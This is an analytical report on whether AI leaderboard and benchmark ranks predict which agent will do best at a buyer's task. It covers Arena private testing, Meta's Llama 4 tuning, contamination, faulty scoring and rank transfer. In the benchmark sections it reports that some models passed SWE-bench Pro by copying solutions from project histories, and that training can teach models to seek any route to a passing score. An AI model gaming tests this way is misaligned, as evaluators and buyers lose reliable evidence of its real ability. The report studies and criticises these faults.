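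Huang and colleagues' result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Both were versions of GPT-4, so a buyer would probably have lost little by choosing either. They searched for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, but removing two at random would almost never change the winner. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in a ranking of NBA results, and few people would call basketball rankings worthless because of that.

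The rankings in the arenas for image questions, web design and web search were more robust, though removing between 0.09% and 0.25% of the votes still changed the winner. On MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with expert judges, changing the winner required removing 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the carefully constructed questions and expert judges explain the difference. But MT-bench compared only six models, and wider gaps between them could also explain it.

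Careless voting is a more realistic threat to the order than the loss of two particular votes. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places.

### Narrowing gaps

Arena's order has probably become harder to establish since then, because the models' ratings are closer together. Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and tenth place shrank by 53%, the gap to 20th place by 61%, and the gap to 50th place by 66%. The number of votes needed to confirm a lead is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap 53% smaller takes about four and a half times as many votes.

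Some of the narrowing may come from the growing number of models, because the tenth best tends to be closer to the best when more models enter, even if no developer has caught up. But the number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold over the same period, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Visitors may also no longer see much difference between strong models on everyday prompts. Ratings would then converge even if the models still differed on harder work, such as a disputed refund that spans several orders.

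### Turnover at the top

Even when the order is certain, it may change before a buyer can use it. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 59 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It replaced Claude Opus 5.5, which had led version 5 of the index for one day. Carbon also led AutomationBench-AA, the component most similar to the shop's refund work. But Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, so most shops could not buy it.

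By 17 November, less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 had displaced Carbon. The next day, Google's own Gemini 4 Neon also passed Carbon, entering in third place with 61 points (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

At least nine models led or shared the lead in under eleven months of 2026, about one every five weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led early in the year, one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. A Google model took the lead in February, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported, and Claude Fable 5 took it in June, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Carbon and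 Fable 5.2 all led or shared the lead between August and mid-November. All nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the leading developers changed much less than the order of their models.

Many organisations take longer than five weeks to buy software and connect it to their systems. If the shop had started in August, when Opus 5 was first, and taken three months to choose, test and install an agent, four other models would have led or shared the lead before it finished. A public body whose formal tender took a year would be using a ranking several model generations old.

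An agent that loses first place still handles refunds as well as it did before, so a buyer can often ignore a new leader that is a point or two ahead. Larger gaps are harder to ignore, and they can develop within one purchasing cycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index in February with 57 points. By 30 September it scored 30 on a harder version of the index, while GPT-6 Astra and Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). An organisation that took seven months to install February's leader would have started with a model 23 points behind the best ones on the same test.

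## Can developers raise a rank without building a better agent?

Yes, and at least one large developer has done so. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, enter a different version from the one it releases, train a model on the test's answers, or benefit from faults in the scoring. Researchers have found each of these problems on a prominent leaderboard or benchmark. They haven't shown that any of these problems explains the ranks of today's top models, but the top scores are so close that a small boost can move a model up several places.

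### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer usually finishes a training project with several candidate versions of a model. If it enters them all in an arena anonymously and publishes only the highest rating, it learns which version visitors like best, which may reflect a real difference. But the published rating will also tend to be too high, because picking the highest of several noisy ratings favors versions that got lucky (the winner's curse).

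The most detailed evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled records of about 2 million Arena comparisons and audited 243 models from 42 developers. To find private entries, they collected 5,800 comparisons from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image questions. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs.

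These counts are approximate, because a model can misidentify its maker and the three months happened to include a major Meta launch. The authors also disclose that eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. But the operators don't deny that private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models.

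Singh and colleagues could not see the ratings of Meta's private versions, so they estimated the gain with a simulation and two trials on Arena. In the simulation, publishing the best of 20 versions raised the expected rating by about 50 points, enough to win 57% of votes, excluding ties, against an otherwise equal model. (A summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 versions, which is inconsistent with this result.) The trials used Cohere's own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

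### How large is the gain?

In *Our response*, Arena disputed a claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. This criticism is fair, because a 50-point gain from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points in their ratings, and the only evidence from real versions is the pair of trials.

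Arena also pointed out that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable between copies with about a thousand votes each. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

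Arena's operators estimate that testing 50 versions adds around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. This is plausible, because if 50 equally good versions each had 3,000 votes, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum under Arena's current rules, it would score about 25 points too high.

Arena's estimate covers only the gain from luck and excludes any gain from finding the version that visitors prefer. Arena's operators consider that second gain a good thing because they think a benchmark should help people find the best model. Whether a buyer benefits depends on how closely the visitors' preferences match the buyer's needs.

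### Who could use private testing

Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large developers. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity to test. It said large laboratories submitted more models because they built more. Arena also said that, counting image models, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

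However, in the same response Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple versions. A smaller developer reading the old policy could easily have missed this option. Cohere's figures also include the versions it entered for the study.

In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this ignored the incentive the policy creates. A company that can hide its weaker results has good reason to enter dozens of models. The public also loses useful information about how often the company's attempts fail.

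### Learning from arena data

Private testing also gives developers data. If a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can record the visitor's prompt each time the model appears in a comparison. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

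Arena answered that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and counted open-weight models separately. Together the two groups come to 38.6%. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest laboratories often had several of them. That policy is reasonable for a website, but it still gives the leading laboratories more data to learn from.

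This data could help a developer because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

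| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the MMLU exam fell slightly. This suggests the gain was specific to Arena's kind of prompt, though MMLU is only one other test. Arena replied that the experiment isn't evidence about Arena ratings because it involved no human votes. It is some evidence, because ArenaHard results track Arena's ranking closely. But that correlation among ordinary models doesn't guarantee that people would favor a specially trained one as much as GPT-4o did. The experiment also started from a weak model, and a leading developer with plenty of chat data would probably gain less.

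### What Arena changed

Arena adopted some recommendations from *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025.

The operators also planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes after release, if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. They later broadened this rule. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 they have tagged any anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after its release.

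But Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows the practice that started the dispute. Developers may test multiple versions before release, receive the results privately, and withdraw a version before its rating settles. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three, but Arena has done neither.

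If Arena pools old and new votes, 3,000 new votes on top of 3,000 from testing would halve the part of a rating that comes from luck. A buyer can avoid much of that luck by ignoring scores tagged preliminary. But new votes won't remove the advantage of a version the developer designed to please Arena's visitors.

### Ranking one version and releasing another

Meta took this kind of tuning further with Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model released on 5 April 2025. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the one people could download.

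Arena then published more than 2,000 of the version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The version dropped from second place to fifth under Arena's style control, which statistically adjusts for length and formatting. The released model came 32nd when Arena tested it.

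Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets, and attributed reports of uneven quality to hosting services that were still adjusting their software. Hosting problems may explain some users' complaints, but they don't explain the gap on Arena, since Meta's announcement had identified the ranked model as a different version.

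Nine months later, The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But he was leaving on bad terms and had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account adds little to what Arena had already established.

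The 30-place drop overstates how much worse the released Maverick was. The Decoder noted that many of the gaps between models were tiny, and that the popular Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ranked below some older models. The released Maverick may have been adequate for many jobs, but a buyer who chose it because Maverick was second on Arena would have received a different version from the one ranked second.

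The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* connects this case with the 27 private versions, noting that one developer tested them before releasing one that ranked second. Without the private ratings, we can't tell how much of that rank came from choosing among versions and how much from tuning for style.

Arena has since closed part of this gap. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also let a developer choose the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for tests of a public model. The newer rules omit this permission, though Arena may still allow the practice.

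### Answers in the training data

A developer can gain an advantage on a fixed benchmark without intending to if the test's questions or answers get into a model's training data, which is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems are real bugs that programmers fixed years ago. The fixes, discussions and release notes are public, and developers train models on public code.

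OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and in February 2026 it advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes evidence of contamination, including that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the task did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included that name and roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

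Second, OpenAI set up an automatic search for memorised answers:

1. GPT-5 received a task's description, correct fix and tests, and had 15 turns to question another model about the task.
2. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much specific information the other model had revealed.
3. For strong cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions.

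GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced details of some fixes, sometimes word for word. OpenAI concluded that every leading model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

This is strong evidence that contamination exists but weak evidence about its size, because OpenAI published striking examples rather than the share of tasks each model had memorized or the points it gained. If all the models had similar advantages, their scores could be too high while their order was roughly right. Some of the memorized knowledge is also useful in practice. A model that has memorized the history of Django, a popular web framework, may be better at fixing Django, though not at working in the shop's private refund software.

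OpenAI also examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many tests rejected correct solutions because they required a particular function name or checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. An agent that solved every problem except these 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that limit, a gain could easily come from remembering what the hidden tests require.

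The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to discredit the test, since contamination can make rivals look better. Both leading agents that month used a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones, and anyone can inspect the faulty tests it described.

### Passing without solving the task

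OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice later in 2026. The best score on the newer test's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of them broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

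Even if the top model solved every task that OpenAI did not call broken, between 8 and 14 points of its 80.3% score must have come from broken tasks. A model can sometimes pass a vague task without cheating, by guessing what it requires. But some tests checked so little of the requested work that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

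The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings, after finding that some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' saved histories. A developer can benefit from such copying without planning it, if training has taught the model to look for any way to get a passing score.

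Benchmarks outside coding also have faulty scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for agent benchmarks and uses it to audit ten popular ones. Its two main conditions are that only an agent with the ability being tested should be able to solve a task, and that a passing grade should mean the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults under the first condition, and seven had faults under the second.

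The fault most relevant to the shop was in τ-bench Airline, a customer-service test and a forerunner of τ²-bench. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules make unchangeable, and a good agent should refuse them. The scoring gave an empty response the same credit as a reasoned refusal. As a result, an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o.

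The size of the error varied widely on other benchmarks. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct answers by 31 points. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the overstatement was only 5.2%.

These results show what a test would accept, not what ranked agents did. The agent that gave empty answers was not one that anybody was trying to sell. The best evidence that weak scoring changes real rankings comes from earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite. It found that SWE-bench Verified's tests sometimes accept incorrect fixes, which put 24% of the top 50 entries in the wrong position. Those entries were so close together that a few wrongly accepted fixes could have moved an agent several places.

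Scoring faults can also lower a rank. In April 2025, when Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", Llama 4 Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick's rose by only one point.

Operators can repair such faults once they find them. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, they reduced the test's overestimate of agents' success by 33 percentage points. Arena has also repaired its leaderboard for agents. Until 30 September 2026, the leaderboard's steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this gave models that made more mistakes more chances to pass. In October, Arena replaced its measure of how well agents handle failed commands, and many models changed position.

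### The operators' interests

Arena depends on the developers it ranks for access to their models, often without charge, and its visitors come partly to try the newest ones. It also tests developers' unreleased models and gives the developers conversation data to help them improve. Arena began as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Contrary Research, but is now a company with investors, and its changelog refers to "our customers". If those customers include developers on the leaderboard, Arena earns money from companies whose products it judges.

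This gives Arena a reason to make rules that large developers like, such as unlimited private tests and private results. No evidence has come to light that Arena changes scores for money. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the calculations, but not the private tests. Arena also has a reason to protect its reputation. It publicly criticised Meta, one of the heaviest users of its private testing, and then published the released model's much lower rank.

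### Do today's leaders owe their places to this?

Outsiders would find it hard to establish that a developer had raised a rank without building a better agent, because they would need either the unpublished ratings of private versions or a new test that no developer had seen. The known cases are mostly from 2025 and early 2026, and the models involved are no longer at the top.

There is some evidence that the current leaders are strong. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were first or second on both the Artificial Analysis and Epoch indexes in September, and tuning for one arena's visitors would not produce that result. But developers may tune for several public benchmarks at once, so agreement between indexes is less reassuring when they use similar tests. Good results on private tasks are more convincing.

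An 11-point boost on Arena can easily reorder models within 20 points of one another, but it can't lift a weak model past rivals that are 150 points ahead. If all the large developers use the same methods, their advantages partly cancel out, and smaller developers that don't use them lose the most. The shop could then miss a cheaper open-weight model because it ranks a few places too low to make the shortlist.

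## Does a high rank predict success on a different task?

When two agents are far apart in ability, the one that ranks higher on one benchmark will usually do better on others too. But most buyers are choosing among a few leading agents, and rank is much weaker evidence of which of those will do best at a particular job. Nearly all the research compares one benchmark with another, so researchers know less about how ranks relate to results in real use.

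### Evidence from image recognition

The best-known evidence that ranks carry over predates today's agents and comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that models have to label correctly. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed for the top of its leaderboard. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this competition had produced models that were good only at the original test images. They gathered 10,000 new photographs from the same website, had them labelled in the same way, and tested more than 60 existing models on them.

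Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress in the field. The order hardly changed. New accuracy closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that led by one point on the old images therefore led by slightly more than one point on the new ones. Newer models also tended to lose less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had mostly been tuning to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

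The original leader dropped to third on the new images and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2%, so the change means very little. The order held so well partly because the models' original accuracies ranged widely, from 21% to 83%. The researchers also made the new test as close a copy of the old one as they could, so the result shows that ranks hold on new examples of the same task, but not that they hold on a different task.

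Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues more broadly in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings, not scores, are the main information a benchmark provides about performance elsewhere. The order of models on ImageNet held on many other image collections. One of them, ImageNot, consists of noisy web material, and its creators designed it to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When researchers trained the important models of the ImageNet period from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about ImageNet using validity theory, the study of which conclusions a test result can support.

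### Why language models may be different

Hardt doubts that this stability extends to today's leaderboards. In the ImageNet period, researchers usually trained competing models on the same data. Developers now train on huge collections of web text that differ from company to company, so a weaker model can win a benchmark because its training data happened to include more material like the test. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes the stronger claim that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data.

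Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers some support for this. The same models ranked differently on two benchmarks of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but the two rankings became much more similar once every model had practised on the task. Equal preparation is useful to a researcher who wants to know which model is fundamentally better, but less useful to the online shop, which will run the model as the developer sells it, with whatever preparation for refunds it has had.

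Hardt's other concern is that adding weak models to some popular composite indexes can change the order of the strongest models. This can happen if an index uses ranks or Elo ratings, which depend on the other models included, but not if it is a plain average of test scores.

### A common factor across benchmarks

Benchmarks rank current models fairly similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares 15 benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is only somewhat higher for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics (0.79), than for two in different categories (0.68). A model that does well in mathematics therefore usually does well in coding too.

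Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find what the benchmarks have in common. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. The first component, "general capability", accounts for about half the variation, and every major benchmark has a positive weight in it. The next component is much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at agentic work, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

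Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves everything a model does. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters to a buyer with an unusual task. If the contingent explanation is right, a high rank predicts success on the kinds of work developers have focused on, but may predict little about how well a model handles a shop's peculiar refund rules. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

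Differences in model size and age can also explain some of the agreement between rankings. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a leaderboard of open models and found that the main factor the scores shared appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about age. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will finish in the same order on almost any test, and a buyer could choose between them without a leaderboard.

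### Evidence from agents

The best case for trusting an agent's rank, rather than its score, comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, so Ndzomga investigated whether a subset of the tasks could replace the full set, using data from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga chose the subset using some agents' results, then used it to predict how other agents would do on the full benchmark. In the harder versions, the other agents were newer or had a scaffold that no agent in the first group used.

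Predictions of the order held up in all five versions, with Spearman's rho between 0.90 and 0.96, but predictions of the scores were less reliable. R², the share of variation in scores that the predictions explained, was 0.90 when Ndzomga held back one agent at a time, but 0.65 for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold and 0.54 for a random fifth of the agents. A change that lowers every agent's score by a similar amount makes the predicted scores wrong without changing the order, as also happened on ImageNet.

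These correlations are somewhat inflated because they use whichever way of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark. The averages across all the methods run from 0.85 to 0.91. The subset is also part of the benchmark it predicts. On τ-bench Airline, Ndzomga's preferred method keeps 28 of the 50 tasks, so more than half of the predicted score comes from the tasks used to predict it. Even a high correlation between some airline tasks and the full airline set doesn't show that those tasks would predict how agents rank on refunds.

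*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) avoids the overlap by comparing its public tasks with a separate set that it holds back. The two sets ranked 25 entries with a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Kendall's tau is another rank correlation, based on counting pairs. Without ties, the share of pairs that both lists put in the same order is

(tau + 1) / 2

A tau of 0.87 means about 280 of the 300 possible pairs were in the same order in both sets. That is strong agreement, but the hidden tasks were again the same kind as the public ones.

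Agreement is much less consistent between benchmarks that set different kinds of work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues ran agents on six dissimilar benchmarks. Rank correlations between the benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, so a high rank on one was at least a mildly good sign for another. But a buyer could rely on rank quite heavily at 0.85 and hardly at all at 0.32, and usually can't tell which is closer to the correlation for their own task.

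Choosing a benchmark that looks like the job only partly solves this. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares how ten models rank on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Tasks with similar questions tended to give similar rankings, but similarity accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in agreement. Two pairs of closely related tasks, which differed in how they were run and marked, had a Kendall's tau of only 0.29 and 0.24. In one of these pairs, a model ranked five places higher on one task than on the other. With so few models, both figures are imprecise, and neither is clearly different from zero. Still, the shop should check how a customer-service benchmark awards marks as well as what its customers ask for.

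### A competition with hidden questions

Critics of leaderboards are most struck by a result from a competition to build agents for industrial maintenance. The agents looked up sensor data, matched faults to the sensors that could detect them, and grouped repair orders, mostly for the chillers that cool large buildings. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered, but only about two dozen ever scored above zero.

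The competition had two tracks. In planning, teams rewrote the prompts that divide a job into steps. In execution, they rewrote the software that carries the steps out. Each entry received a public score on 11 questions, and the organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden questions:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
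| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public with hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | about 0.36 to 0.87 | about −0.64 to 0.45 |

The interval for execution is from *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, and the one for planning comes from a standard approximation.

Patel and colleagues conclude that public standing in the execution track did not predict hidden performance, but their data are far too thin to support that. The interval is compatible with a ranking that is moderately useful, useless, or moderately wrong. The thirteen teams had only five different public scores among them, so many were tied. Each question was worth about nine percentage points. The public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5% by getting five questions right instead of eight, a change with a standard error of about 20 points.

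The design of the competition also made a high correlation unlikely. Every team had to use the same model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, so the entries were probably much closer in ability than the agents on an ordinary leaderboard. The hidden questions also didn't test a really different task. The main text describes them as covering unseen types of equipment, but the appendix shows that most concern the same machines. One public question is about a chiller's events in June 2020, and its hidden partner is about the same chiller's events in the first week of that month. It would be very strange if doing well on one didn't help at all with the other, so luck is a more plausible explanation for the lack of a high correlation.

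The planning result deserves more weight and is fairly favourable to ranks. A correlation of 0.69 from only 11 questions on each side suggests that the higher-ranked teams really were better. Their scores still fell by 11 points on average. Some of this drop is probably the winner's curse, because each team could make up to 50 attempts and the organisers kept the one with the best public score.

### From test scores to real use

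Buyers care about results in actual use, which are harder to collect than scores on a second benchmark. Two careful studies compare these results with test scores. Both mainly show that test scores overstate what people get from a model, which doesn't tell us whether the top-ranked model is still the best in use.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* in 2026. For the study, four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 fixes that five models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had accepted years earlier, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. A model whose fixes were approved as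 often as the human ones would therefore get 100%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the benchmark's automated tests. The models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

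If maintainers rejected the same proportion of every model's work, the ranking would stay the same, but there is a hint that they did not. GPT-5 passed the automated tests on 61 of the 95 problems, close to Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The benchmark would not have shown this difference to a buyer who cared about readable code. However, five models and three software projects are too few to show much about rankings in general. The models also had only one attempt, without the feedback that a human programmer would get. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults, and it explicitly does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

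The gap was wider in a medical trial at the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

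When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than the people who didn't use them. This was partly because people left out information the model needed, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds of the conversations or more, but participants often left it out of their final answer.

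Bean and colleagues then checked whether existing tests could have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them. Replacing the participants with a model playing the patient didn't predict the results well either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did badly in different situations from real people. A customer-service benchmark in which a model plays the customer could have the same weakness, since real customers forget order numbers and describe the wrong parcel.

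This is a serious warning about scores, but only weak evidence about ranks. The comparison with MedQA covers 30 combinations of three models and ten situations. It mostly tests whether a model that does well on exam questions about a condition, such as gallstones, also helps people in the scenario about that condition. It is not mainly a test of whether the model with the best exam score is the best one to use. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when the models worked alone but mentioned them most often in conversations with people, which hints that ranks may not carry over. But the uncertainty ranges for the conversations overlap, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. The trial took place in 2024, and current models may be much better at asking for missing details.

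### Why ranks can work for the field and fail for the shortlist

The evidence for and against ranks conflicts less than it seems to, because a correlation depends on which candidates are included. Height predicts basketball ability well among all adults but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall, so differences in their ability come mostly from other qualities. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

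If r is the correlation between leaderboard scores and results on the buyer's task across the whole field, and u is the spread of leaderboard scores on the shortlist divided by their spread in the field (both as standard deviations), the correlation on the shortlist is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose that r is an excellent 0.9, and that the shortlisted agents have 0.3 times the spread of the field. Then

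r′ = 0.9 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.09) = 0.27 / 0.513 = 0.53

If scores follow a roughly normal distribution, a correlation of 0.9 means that, of two agents picked at random, the one with the higher leaderboard score is also better at the buyer's task about 86% of the time. At a correlation of 0.53, this falls to about 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

A ratio of 0.3 is plausible. In a normally distributed field, the top 1% have about 0.31 times the spread of the whole. Demirer and colleagues counted 651 models on OpenRouter, so the top 1% would be a shortlist of six or seven. For the top 10%, the ratio is 0.41 and the correlation falls only to 0.65. If the correlation starts at a more typical value, such as Epoch AI's median of 0.73, a ratio of 0.3 lowers it to 0.31. The higher-ranked of two shortlisted agents would then be better only about 60% of the time.

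These results are rough because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere, and strictly applies to ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations. But Epoch AI describes the same effect in real data, noting that benchmarks covering only recent models may well rank some of them differently.

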